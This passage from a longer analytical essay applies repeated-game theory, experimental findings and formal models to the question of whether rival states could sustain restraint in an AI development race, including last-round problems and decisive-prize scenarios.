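
A's behaviour now = i × (A's behaviour before) + j × (B's behaviour before) + other influences.

A positive i means A tends to continue its earlier behaviour, and a positive j means A responds in kind. The study found that the great powers tended to reciprocate both friendlier and hostile behaviour. It also found considerable inertia, and some responses that ran through the third country. It favoured sustained cooperative initiatives over isolated gestures.

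These results fit repeated-game theory better than the view that rivals always exploit cooperation, but they do not show that the theory is correct. Governments might respond in kind from anger or habit, without thinking about future rounds. Reciprocity can also keep two states hostile, just as one error can keep two tit-for-tat players retaliating against each other. News reports also cover speeches, visits and public threats much better than secret weapons programmes. A government that answered a friendly speech with another might still have been building missiles as fast as it could, and in AI that kind of hidden development would matter most.

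The equation also treats each country as a single actor. Joanne Gowa criticised Axelrod's book on this ground in 1986, arguing that domestic politics shapes what states want and do, so a theory of self-interested individuals may not apply to them. Tit-for-tat, for example, requires a government to change course quickly when its rival does. Oye had already noticed that arms manufacturers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when the other side has cancelled its own. Leaders may find it easier to win support for a fixed policy than for a conditional one.

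American policy in the 1950s shows how much this can matter. In Evangelista's account, Eisenhower and Dulles saw the arms race as costly, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, did not, because their services benefited from it. Evangelista thinks the Chiefs could block concessions to the Soviet Union. Fearon replies that they had no formal veto, although their testimony to Congress could sometimes have the same effect. The private firms that build most AI also have their own payoffs.

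## When does a known end make cooperation unravel?

Cooperation in a repeated game depends on players being able to respond to a breach in a later round. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, and this can undermine cooperation in every earlier round. Game theorists call this the last-period problem. Rival powers seldom know when their rivalry will end, so it matters how much of the argument still holds when the end is uncertain or merely becoming more likely.

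### Backward induction in ten rounds

Suppose two players play the usual prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, exactly ten times. In round 10 they have no later rounds to influence, so both defect, whatever has happened before. In round 9 both know that their choices can't change what happens in round 10, so they defect then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to round 8 and so on back to round 1. Each player finishes with 10 points instead of the 30 they would each get if both cooperated in every round.

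Threats of punishment can't sustain cooperation when both players know which round is the last. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, credit John Nash with first noticing that mutual defection in every round remains the only Nash equilibrium. If a plan includes any cooperation, there must be a last round in which someone cooperates. That player would gain by defecting in that round, and the rival can't punish this because the rival already plans to defect in every later round.

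The argument assumes that both players know which round is the last. It also assumes that the stage game has only one equilibrium, so that earlier play cannot change what they do in the last round. Finally, the players' rationality and payoffs must be common knowledge, meaning that each player knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Each step backward requires another layer of this knowledge. For example, to be sure that the rival will defect in round 9, a player must be sure that the rival expects defection in round 10.

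In 1978 Reinhard Selten described the chain-store paradox, a conflict between backward induction and common sense. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a local business decides whether to open a competing shop. If one does, the chain can share the market or start a price war, which would cost it more than sharing. A price war in the last town would deter nobody, so the chain shares the market there. It then has no reason to fight in the nineteenth town either, and by backward induction it never fights. Yet a sensible manager would surely fight the first few challengers to scare off the rest, and Selten himself found that answer more convincing.

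### An uncertain end

If the game has the same chance of continuing after every round, there is no known last round from which backward induction can start. The discount factor already accounts for this chance, and cooperation can be stable if the chance is high enough. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2004) compared games that ended at random with games that had a known end, and found that the prospect of future rounds significantly reduced opportunism.

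Cooperation can also unravel in a game with no fixed last round. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) gives an example in which T is 5, R is 2, P is 0 and S is −3. The chance of another round starts close to 1 and falls towards 1/2 without ever reaching it. Defection in every round is then the only equilibrium outcome. If T is 4 instead, and the chance falls slowly enough, cooperation can last forever. The grim-trigger formula explains the difference, since it requires a discount factor (here, the chance of another round) of at least 0.6 in the first game and 0.5 in the second. Once the chance drops below 0.6 in the first game, cooperation can't be sustained, and backward induction rules it out in the earlier rounds too. Benoît and Krishna conclude that players need a severe enough threat late in the game, and that an infinite horizon is neither necessary nor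 sufficient for one.

### A chance of continuing that falls to zero

Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, studied games in which the chance of another round falls towards zero but never reaches it. Whether cooperation can survive depends on how fast the chance falls and on whether players can vary how much they cooperate.

With only two moves, as in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation unravels however slowly the chance of another round falls toward zero. Suppose that chance is 90% after round 1, 81% after round 2, 73% after round 3 and so on. A player who cooperates always gives up at least 1 point in the current round, and can gain at most 4 points in each future round, by getting 5 instead of 1. Cooperation therefore can't be worthwhile once players expect less than a quarter of a further round on average. With these chances that happens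 in round 16, even though there is still a 19% chance of a seventeenth round. Both players can work this out, so they defect in round 16 as they would in a last round, and by backward induction they defect in every earlier round too. If the chance fell more slowly, the unraveling would only start from a later round.

The result changes if players can choose how much to cooperate. Suppose each picks a level of restraint x between 0 and 1, which lowers that player's payoff by x² and raises the rival's by 2x. In a single round neither shows any restraint, although both would gain if both did. Cutting restraint to a tenth cuts the rival's gain to a tenth but the player's own loss to a hundredth. When restraint is very small, the loss is so small relative to the gain that even a tiny chance of another round can sustain cooperation. In the example below, any breach ends all restraint for good.

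| Round | Restraint by each player | Gain from cheating | Chance of another round | Expected loss next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 in 10 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1 in 100 | 0.000002 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00000002 |

The expected loss is about twice the gain in every round, however long the game goes on, so neither player ever cheats.

Let δₜ be the chance that the game reaches round t once it has reached the round before. Bernheim and Dasgupta proved that, in games with graded moves of this kind, some cooperation can survive only if the sum

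ln δ₁/2 + ln δ₂/4 + ln δ₃/8 + …

stays finite and does not fall to minus infinity. The result requires smooth payoffs and a one-round equilibrium that both players could improve on together.

The powers of 2 come from the squared cost. A player who cheats in round t gains xₜ² and risks losing about 2δₜ₊₁xₜ₊₁, so the next round's restraint must be at least

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ²/(2δₜ₊₁).

If the chance of continuing stayed constant, restraint could shrink by repeated squaring, which roughly doubles the number of zeros after the decimal point each round. A falling chance slows that shrinkage. Restraint can still shrink fast enough to be sustained if the chance falls tenfold each round, as in the table, but not if its number of zeros doubles each round, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100 million and so on. In the second case, players who began with restraint of 0.001 would need about 0.00005 in round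 2, 0.00001 in round 3 and 0.008 in round 4. The chance of another round after that is 1 in 10 quadrillion, which is far too small to protect restraint of 0.008, and starting with less restraint would only delay the failure.

The condition is therefore easy to meet, but it guarantees very little cooperation. In the table, restraint starts at 1% of its full level and soon almost disappears. But Benoît and Krishna show that if a long period with a high, steady chance of continuing comes first, even a small late threat can support any outcome the folk theorem allows during most of that period.

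A rivalry in which each year makes a decisive AI breakthrough more likely partly resembles these games. A promise never to build a certain system is a yes-or-no choice, so it would unravel. A limit on computing power might not, but only if a slight slowdown does a state almost no harm. The model also assumes that the players can't affect the chance of another round, so it doesn't cover games that one of them can end.

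### Threats that still work in the last round

A known end undermines cooperation less when the stage game has several equilibria. Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* that, under weak conditions, a long enough game with a fixed end can then produce almost any average payoffs the folk theorem allows. The main condition is that each player does better in one stage-game equilibrium than in another.

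Suppose we add a third move, all-out hostility, to the prisoner's dilemma. If both players choose it, each gets −2, and if only one does, each gets −4. Mutual hostility is then a second equilibrium, because a player facing hostility does best by being hostile too. The players can agree to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, and to turn hostile for the rest of the game if anyone defects early. A player who defects in round 9 gains 2 points but loses 3 in round 10, getting −2 instead of 1. Defecting earlier loses even more, so cooperation lasts for nine rounds. The agreement is weak because the punishment hurts both players, who could instead agree to forget the breach and get 1 each.

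Players can also create a threat by putting money aside. In another of Benoît and Krishna's examples, two players pay into a joint account that will hold 8 points at the end of the game. Each then proposes a division, and they receive nothing unless the proposals match. An equal split can be an equilibrium, and so can giving all 8 points to either player. The players can therefore plan to split the points equally if both cooperate, and to give them all to the other player if one cheats. The cheater would lose 4 points, more than the 3 gained by cheating. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) calculates how much commitment such schemes need, and finds that a horizon of two or three rounds is enough for most prisoner's dilemmas. But somebody has to hold the deposits and release them as agreed, and rival powers may have nobody they both trust with that.

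### Doubts about the rival

*Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) drops the assumption of common knowledge. It shows that players may cooperate despite a known end if they are slightly unsure of each other's options, motives or behaviour.

Suppose a rival in a ten-round game either plays grim trigger or defects in every round. A player could cooperate for nine rounds, unless the rival defects, and then defect in the tenth. Against grim trigger, this earns 32 points, compared with 14 for defecting throughout. Against a constant defector, it earns 9 points, compared with 10. Cooperating first is therefore better if the chance that the rival plays grim trigger is more than 1 in 19, or about 5%. In a 100-round game, the threshold falls to 1 in 199, because the possible loss is still one point while the possible gain rises from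 18 points to 198.

Rational players then have a reason to imitate the committed type. A player who defects early reveals that they are not committed, and loses the rival's cooperation for the rest of the game. Both may therefore cooperate until the end is close, even if neither is committed. The same idea can resolve the chain-store paradox. If local businesses think the manager might enjoy price wars, fighting the first challenger can deter many others.

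This explains how cooperation can happen without showing that it will. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin found in 1986 that the right kind of doubt can support almost any outcome of a long game. They thought that asking which kinds of irrationality were plausible might rule out some outcomes. Benoît and Krishna show that a single kind of doubt can support all these outcomes, so that method fails.

### Near-optimal play

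Roy Radner assumed that players accept a result close to the best available. If both play grim trigger for ten rounds, each earns 30. Either could earn 32 by defecting in the last round, but players who don't mind losing 0.2 points per round will keep cooperating. In a game of 100 rounds, the loss is only 0.02 per round. Benoît and Krishna object that a loss can be small relative to the whole game but large relative to what is left near the end. In the last round, a player who cooperates gives up 2 points out of a possible 5. A government might pass up small gains in an ordinary year, but would be unlikely to pass up a gain that settled the rivalry.

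*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) proposes a different kind of equilibrium, in which a player follows grim trigger with the same probability at every point in the game. Cooperation then survives in a game known to last H rounds if (H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R). With the usual payoffs, this means three rounds or more. Backward induction requires players to treat the last round differently, which these players can't do.

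### What people do when they know the end

Selten and Stoecker (1986), in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, had 35 students play 25 ten-round games against changing opponents. In the last five games, 96% of pairs cooperated for at least the first four rounds, and once somebody defected, cooperation did not return. As they played more games, the students planned to defect in earlier rounds. The average planned round fell from 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25, counting students who never planned to defect as 11. In the final game, the average ranged from 5.5 to 9.0 across groups of students.

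These students had to learn to cooperate, and only later discovered the advantage of defecting near the end. This order is a problem for Kreps and colleagues' explanation, which predicts the mature pattern from the start. Three of the students refused on principle to be the first to defect.

Other experiments seemed to contradict the finding that cooperation breaks down earlier with experience. James Andreoni and John Miller reported in 1993 that first defections came later as players gained experience. To explain the apparent conflict, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel re-analysed five earlier experiments with 340 subjects and ran a new one in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). New York University students played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds. Mutual cooperation was worth 51 and mutual defection 39. In the easy version, defecting against a cooperator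 (T) was worth 63 and cooperating against a defector (S) was worth 22. In the difficult version, T was 87 and S was 5.

The table compares the first 15 games with the later ones. The confidence needed compares grim trigger with permanent defection, as before.

| Version | Confidence needed | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in last round | Average round of first defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
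| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% → 20% | 4% → 3% | 1.5 → 1.3 |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% → 57% | 8% → 4% | 2.8 → 3.1 |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% → 45% | 10% → 4% | 1.9 → 1.7 |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% → 88% | 9% → 3% | 5.3 → 5.3 |

People seem to cooperate more in longer games mainly because cooperation is more valuable there. Many researchers had thought the reason was that people can't reason back through so many rounds. But the two versions in which players need the same confidence to cooperate produced similar cooperation in round 1, although one was twice as long.

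Embrey and colleagues also explain the contradictory results. Inexperienced players often switch back and forth between cooperation and defection. With practice they settle on a threshold strategy, cooperating until a chosen round or until the rival defects, and then defecting for good. This makes early defections rarer. But the best reply to a rival who plans to defect in round 7 is to defect in round 6, so the thresholds gradually move earlier. The average round of first defection reflects both effects, so it can move either way. In the easy eight-round game, among pairs that got past the first round, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved about one round earlier for every ten games played.

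Unraveling can be very slow. When the researchers simulated 1,000 games using what they had learned about each student, cooperation in round 1 stayed above 80% in the easy eight-round version but quickly fell below 10% in the others. Speed of response may matter too. Friedman and Oprea concluded from their experiments that backward induction loses its force when players can react quickly, because a player who defects first then gains very little.

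Mao and colleagues (2017) studied long-run play with people instead of simulations. They recruited 113 people online, and 94 completed the study, playing 20 ten-round games a day on 20 weekdays in August 2015. For about a week, players gradually began defecting earlier in the games. After that, the researchers found no significant change from one day to the next, and overall cooperation stayed above 84%. They attribute this to 36 players, almost 40%, who nearly always cooperated until their partner defected, even though they earned less than the others by doing so. These players gave everyone else a reason to keep cooperating until late in the game. In the researchers' simulations, cooperation unravelled completely if fewer than about one player in ten behaved this way.

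The payoffs favoured cooperation, since a player needed only about 11% confidence that the rival would use grim trigger. Players could also guess that they would meet the same people again. In all three experiments, cooperation usually broke down shortly before a known end, but the results differ on whether the breakdown keeps moving earlier. Selten and Stoecker's students were still shifting to earlier defection when their 25 games ended, while a week of Mao's experiment included more than 100 games.

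Two rival powers would reach the end of their rivalry only once, so they could not learn from repeated endings as these players did. They might cooperate for longer, or their analysts might work out the advantage of defecting early without practice. In a large group, a minority of committed cooperators makes it worthwhile to cooperate with strangers. Such a minority helps much less when there is only one rival, because a government needs to know whether that particular rival is a committed cooperator.

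## Does a decisive and final prize act like a last round?

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that arms control for AI would probably fail because governments would be too tempted to break out of an agreement. He predicted that the first country with superintelligence could cripple a rival's forces, perhaps even its nuclear deterrent. If progress were fast enough, a lead of a few months might suffice. Any government that took AI seriously enough to worry about safety would also see this, so each would want to race ahead and would fear that the other was about to.

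Aschenbrenner contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but each kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could have overwhelmed the other with a crash programme to build more. An agreement to abolish nuclear weapons would have been much less stable, because a state that secretly built a few would have dominated everyone else. He thinks limits on AI would be unstable for the same reason if a few months' lead were decisive.

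*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes Hunter Ash's more recent version of the argument. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, and its rival's weapons deter it from doing so. Ash argues that building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a rival that held back can't retaliate by starting its own programme after losing. The post rejects Ash's conclusion, arguing that a race could end in disaster for both sides. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* adds that each side may feel forced to launch an unfinished and unsafe system to stop the other from being first.

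In all these versions, the victim of a breach has no later round in which to respond. This is also true in the last round of an ordinary repeated game, but the two situations differ in ways that affect whether restraint can last.

### Three ways a rivalry can end

A rivalry can end on a date both sides know, by chance, or because one side gains by ending it. Only a known date creates the textbook last-period problem. A constant chance of ending merely lowers the discount factor.

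When one side can force the game to end, it chooses which round is the last. The discount factor can't represent this, because it applies to both players alike and neither can influence it. A player who breaks out ends the game and may also collect the prize for ending it.

### Why patience cancels out

An invented example shows what changes. Suppose restraint pays each side R in every round, and either side can attempt a breakout at any time. With probability q the attempt succeeds, and the side that made it receives w in that round and every later one. Otherwise the rival wins, and the side that made the attempt receives l for ever. Restraint is stable if

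R/(1 − δ) ≥ [qw + (1 − q)l]/(1 − δ).

Both sides of the condition contain the same factor, 1/(1 − δ), so it cancels and leaves

R ≥ qw + (1 − q)l.

When R is 3, w is 10 and l is 0, restraint is stable only if q is at most 0.3, whatever the discount factor.

| Discount factor | Restraint | Breakout with a 20% chance | Breakout with a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
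| 0.99 | 300 | 200 | 400 |

In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains once and then loses in every later round, so a more patient player gives more weight to the losses. When the prize is decisive and final, victory and defeat both last as long as restraint would have. A more patient government gives more weight to all three in the same proportion, so its patience doesn't favor restraint.

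Rivals in this position can protect restraint by making it more rewarding, making victory less valuable, or making a breakout less likely to succeed, but not by giving more weight to future payoffs. The example is unfavorable to restraint in one respect, because two evenly matched sides that both raced would each expect 5 a round, more than the 3 they get from restraint. This makes it the game that Oye called Deadlock.

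The worse defeat is, the less attractive the gamble becomes. Rearranging the condition gives the highest chance of success at which restraint is still stable:

q ≤ (R − l)/(w − l).

If defeat is worth −20 instead of 0, this limit rises from 0.3 to about 0.77. But a worse defeat also gives each side more reason to fear an attack by the other. Suppose an attempt has a 60% chance of success and the discount factor is 0.9. Lasting restraint is then worth 30 and breaking out is worth −20, so neither side wants to break out if it trusts the other. A side that waits and is attacked in the next round can expect −69. If a government thinks its rival will either hold back for ever or attack in the next round, it should hold back only if it thinks restraint is at least about as likely as attack.

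### A temptation that both sides can foresee

Backward induction can apply again if both sides know when a breakout will become worthwhile. Suppose they have the payoffs just described, and the chance that an attempt succeeds rises by ten percentage points a year. If both try in the same year, each has an even chance of winning, and the race is worth −50 to each.

| Year | Chance of success for one side acting alone | Value of breaking out alone | Value of waiting if both will race next year |
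|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −50 | −42 |
| 2 | 60% | −20 | −42 |
| 3 | 70% | 10 | −42 |
| 4 | 80% | 40 | – |

Lasting restraint is worth 30, so on this measure alone a breakout becomes worthwhile only in year 4. But each side knows in year 3 that the other will race in year 4. Waiting is then worth only −42, while breaking out first is worth 10, so both race in year 3. The same reasoning makes both race in year 2. Waiting is better only in year 1, so restraint lasts one year instead of three.

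A decisive prize therefore acts like a last round when both sides can predict its arrival and each knows that the other can too. Governments disagree about when advanced AI will arrive, and this may prolong their restraint, so a forecast that everyone came to believe could do harm even if it was accurate.

### When a longer future makes conflict more likely

Most breakouts would take time to pay off. To allow for this, let b be the average payoff in the round when one side breaks out and V the average payoff in each round after that. Restraint is stable if

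R ≥ (1 − δ)b + δV.

Patience shifts weight from b to V. It helps restraint if V is lower than b, and undermines it if V is higher.

| | R | b | V | Restraint is stable if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger | 3 | 5 | 1 | δ is at least 1/2 |
| Immediate final prize, 40% chance of success | 3 | 4 | 4 | Never |
| Costly fight for a final prize | 20 | 5 | 50 | δ is at most 1/3 |

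The numbers for the costly fight come from an experiment in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009). In its model, two sides compete for a prize of 100 in every round. Neither trusts the other enough to disarm, so each spends 30 a round on arms. If they settle, they split the prize and each keeps 20. If they fight, the fight destroys 30 of that round's prize, and the winner takes the whole 100 in every later round without arming. The loser gets nothing and can never fight back.

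War is costly now, but it ends the expense of an armed peace. The discount factor above which the two sides fight is

(value destroyed by war)/(value destroyed by war + both sides' arms spending per round),

which is 30/(30 + 60), or 1/3. Without any spending on arms, the figure would be 1 and settlement would always be stable. The result therefore applies to rivals who have to keep spending heavily to stay safe from each other. Mutual restraint that also reduced this spending would remove much of the motive for seeking a final victory.

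McBride and Skaperdas tested the model on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. One decision fixed the outcome for the whole game. The instructions called settlement "split" and conflict "flip" so that the wording would not influence the students.

| Chance of another round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 40 | 55 |
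| 3/4 | 80 | 155 |

The students chose conflict more often when the game was likely to last longer, and the difference was clearest in comparison with single-round games. This is the opposite of what happens in experiments on the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. But the students could not build up trust over several rounds or respond to a breach, and the expected payoffs strongly favoured conflict in the longer games. The experiment is good evidence that people will gamble on a lasting advantage when the odds are attractive, but weaker evidence on whether they would abandon a working relationship to get one.

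*Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) had already shown that valuing the future more can make conflict more wasteful. In its model, waste also rises with the resources the two sides start with, how fast those resources can grow, and how effective conflict is. Rapid growth driven by AI could therefore intensify competition even before anyone reached a decisive lead. The model does not let the two sides settle, so it does not address whether rivals will make peace.

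### Why rivals might fail to bargain

Because a war or a race wastes resources, both sides should prefer a deal that gives each at least as much as it could expect from fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains how the commitment problem may still prevent such a deal. He found that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as strategic territory.

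For example, suppose two states divide something worth 1 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a tenth of it. They are equally strong this year, but from next year A would win a war with 90% probability. B can expect 0.45 a year from fighting now. If B waits, A will be able to demand 0.81 a year from next year, leaving B with 0.19. The most A can offer to keep the peace is everything this year. At a discount factor of 0.9, accepting is worth 2.71 to B, but fighting now is worth 4.5. B accepts only if its discount factor is below about 0.68, so patience again makes conflict more likely.

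In an AI race, B would be the country falling behind. Aschenbrenner expects a short period, before the leader's advantage becomes irreversible, when the trailing country would be strongly tempted to disable its rival's computing clusters. Sabotage could then end restraint even if neither side was close to winning.

Powell also questions the view that wars happen mainly because states are unsure of each other. Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more confident that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy. Better monitoring of AI projects would help rivals avoid mistaken retaliation, but it might also show one of them that it was about to lose for good.

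### A race in which haste does not change the date

Abraham and colleagues, all at RAND, reached a more hopeful result with a different model. In each round, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, with less effort put into reducing risks. The game ends when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, which may happen in any round. Their model uses the following symbols.

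| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Payoff to the country that develops AGI first |
| B | Payoff to the other country |
| c | Cost to each country if AGI arrives while either is accelerating |
| x | Chance that a country at baseline pace wins against one that accelerates (less than 1/2) |
| p | Chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round |
| C | Return per round to each country from ordinary AI progress when both keep to baseline |
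| D | Return per round to each when both accelerate |
| F | Return per round to a country that accelerates alone |

If the countries choose only once and AGI is sure to arrive, they face a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, so the left side is the expected gain from accelerating. When c is greater, each country does best by matching the other's pace, as in a stag hunt.

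In the repeated version, countries that both keep to baseline can expect

(A + B)/2 + [p/(1 − p)]C.

The first part is an even chance of being first. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the average number of rounds that pass before AGI arrives, and each of these brings a return of C. Now suppose that both follow grim trigger and one country accelerates. It has a better chance of winning if AGI arrives in that round. If AGI does not arrive, the country receives F for the round, and both accelerate from then on. Comparing the two totals gives the condition for restraint:

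c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is what a country gains from restraint by avoiding the shared cost and keeping the better returns from ordinary progress. The right side is the temptation to accelerate, which combines a better chance of winning this round with a one-off increase in returns.

Suppose A is 100, B is 0, x is 0.3, c is 10, C is 3, D is 1 and F is 4. These numbers are invented.

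| Chance that AGI does not arrive in a round (p) | Average rounds before AGI | Left side | Right side | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 28.0 | 4.7 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12.0 | 11.5 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 10.5 | 16.6 | No |

Restraint holds when p is above about 0.48, but only because each country expects the other to respond if it accelerates. If one country kept to baseline whatever happened, the other would do better by accelerating at every value of p.

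A long wait for AGI encourages restraint in this model for two reasons. First, the returns from ordinary progress build up while the prize for AGI stays the same size. Second, accelerating affects who wins but not when AGI arrives, so a country that accelerates gains only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, which is unlikely when p is high. In the earlier example, by contrast, a country could end the contest at once and start collecting the prize, so every round of restraint postponed a possible victory.

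Suppose the RAND model allowed a country to bring AGI forward to the current round by accelerating. With the same numbers, the country's expected payoff from accelerating would be 60, which is a 70% chance of winning 100 minus the shared cost of 10. Restraint would then require p to be at least 0.77, so a value of 0.6, which supports restraint in the original model, would no longer be enough. The prospects for restraint on AI therefore depend heavily on how much sooner a determined government could reach AGI by abandoning it.

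The model also assumes that a rival notices the breach after one round. If p is 0.9 and the other numbers stay the same, a breach becomes worthwhile once it can stay hidden for nine rounds. The rival therefore has much more time to detect it if a round is a year than if it is a month. In the version where a breach ends the race at once for a 60-point payoff, detection would come too late to matter.

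Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive because the losing country could still adopt the technology, so their prize ends the race without ruining the loser. If defeat were worth −100 to the loser, restraint would require p to be at least 0.69 instead of 0.48. They also assume that the two countries are identical, with the same beliefs about risks and rewards, and that p is constant. If progress made AGI more likely each year, p could start high enough for restraint and later fall below the threshold. The countries might anticipate this, as they did in the four-year example.

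### Reciprocity when the prize is near

The timing of the prize is also central in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which models a race with a fixed number of development steps, a small benefit at each step and a large prize for finishing first. Unsafe developers move faster than safe ones but risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are reciprocators, who play tit-for-tat with safety as the cooperative move.

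When the prize is near, it matters far more than the benefits along the way. Let s be the speed of an unsafe developer compared with a safe one, and r the risk that its setback occurs. Han and colleagues measure payoffs per step, so finishing faster raises a developer's average. Two safe developers each get half the prize, while two unsafe ones each get s(1 − r) times as much. Safety is therefore better for the pair if

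r > 1 − 1/s.

To be risk dominant, safety must also do better against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer gets half the prize from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, and both amounts are multiplied by s(1 − r). The condition becomes

r > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between these thresholds, both developers would be better off if both were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads.

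Reciprocators do not change these thresholds. Their safe first step puts them behind an unsafe rival, and they lose the whole prize because they never catch up, even if they are unsafe from then on. But when the prize is far away, most of the payoff comes from the benefits at each step, so reciprocators lose little by starting safely, and their threat to copy unsafe behaviour has time to deter rivals. In one simulation with a 60% risk of a setback, unsafe developers dominated when the prize was near, while safe developers and reciprocators did better when it was distant.

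No developer in the model can make up a lost step, so its results exaggerate how badly a reciprocator would do. Stafford and Trager also object, in a preliminary draft of *The IAEA Solution* (2022), that developers in Han and colleagues' model copy whatever has been successful in a population, whereas two governments would choose their moves with each other in mind. But even without imitation, a threat to respond next time is of little use to a side that can't recover from being late.

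Root's June 2026 RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that repetition need not help. Root starts with a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side's dominant strategy is to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI breakthroughs might produce, repeated rounds, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes competition worse. Conditions for cooperation may appear only when Root includes shared risks that accumulate over time.

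This differs from Abraham and colleagues' finding, although both studies describe a race to AGI between the same two countries. Repetition supports restraint when the victim can respond in later rounds, but it can undermine restraint when winning early changes all the later rounds.

### Keeping the weaker side in the game

Rivals could try to design an agreement that leaves both able to respond. Stafford and Trager study one in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Their model is based partly on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power.

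Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer threaten to rejoin, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. A single large payment doesn't solve the problem, because the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge with the laggard keeps it close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise, so the leader always has a reason to keep that promise. Stafford and Trager find that such agreements can work even without perfect monitoring. When the reward for winning is high, however, they work only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large.

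In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner proposes almost the reverse order. The United States would first build a clear lead, then offer China and others a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, in exchange for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. He expects them to agree because they will know they can't win. But by then they would also have no way to hold the United States to its promise, which is the commitment problem Powell describes.

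Sharing knowledge would avoid that problem at some risk to safety. Aschenbrenner thinks a two-year lead would let the leader slow down at dangerous moments, while a two-month lead would leave no margin. A leader that kept its rival close enough to enforce a bargain might therefore give up some of the time it needed to make its systems safe.

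## Would an AI lead be decisive and final, and do the rivals believe it?

Whether rivals hold back depends on what they believe an AI lead would bring, and those beliefs can be wrong. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), notes that fear of an AI-enabled disarming strike could lead a government to attack first even if no such strike is possible. The facts still matter because they influence what governments believe and determine what happens when a government acts on its beliefs.

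An AI lead would settle the rivalry for good only if four things were true: the lead must survive the rival's efforts to catch up, the leader must turn it into military or economic dominance, the rival must be unable to prevent this with nuclear weapons or sabotage, and the dominance must last. Mateusz observes that advocates of racing usually assume premises like these and argue only about whether to race.

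All four conditions must hold, so a government can be fairly confident of each and still doubt that they all do. Suppose restraint is worth 3 a round, lasting dominance 10, and a race that nobody wins 1. Each percentage in the first column assumes that the earlier conditions hold.

| Confidence in each condition | Chance that all four hold | Value per round of breaking out |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | 2.2 |
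| 70% | 24% | 3.2 |
| 80% | 41% | 4.7 |
| 90% | 66% | 6.9 |

Breaking out becomes worthwhile at about 69%, so two advisers who disagree only slightly on each point could give opposite advice. (The example leaves out the chance that the rival wins instead, which would make breaking out less attractive.)

### Does a research lead grow?

The best argument that an AI lead would be decisive and final is that AI now helps to build AI. If the leader's models speed up its research, the leader gets the next models sooner, and those speed up its research again. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement.

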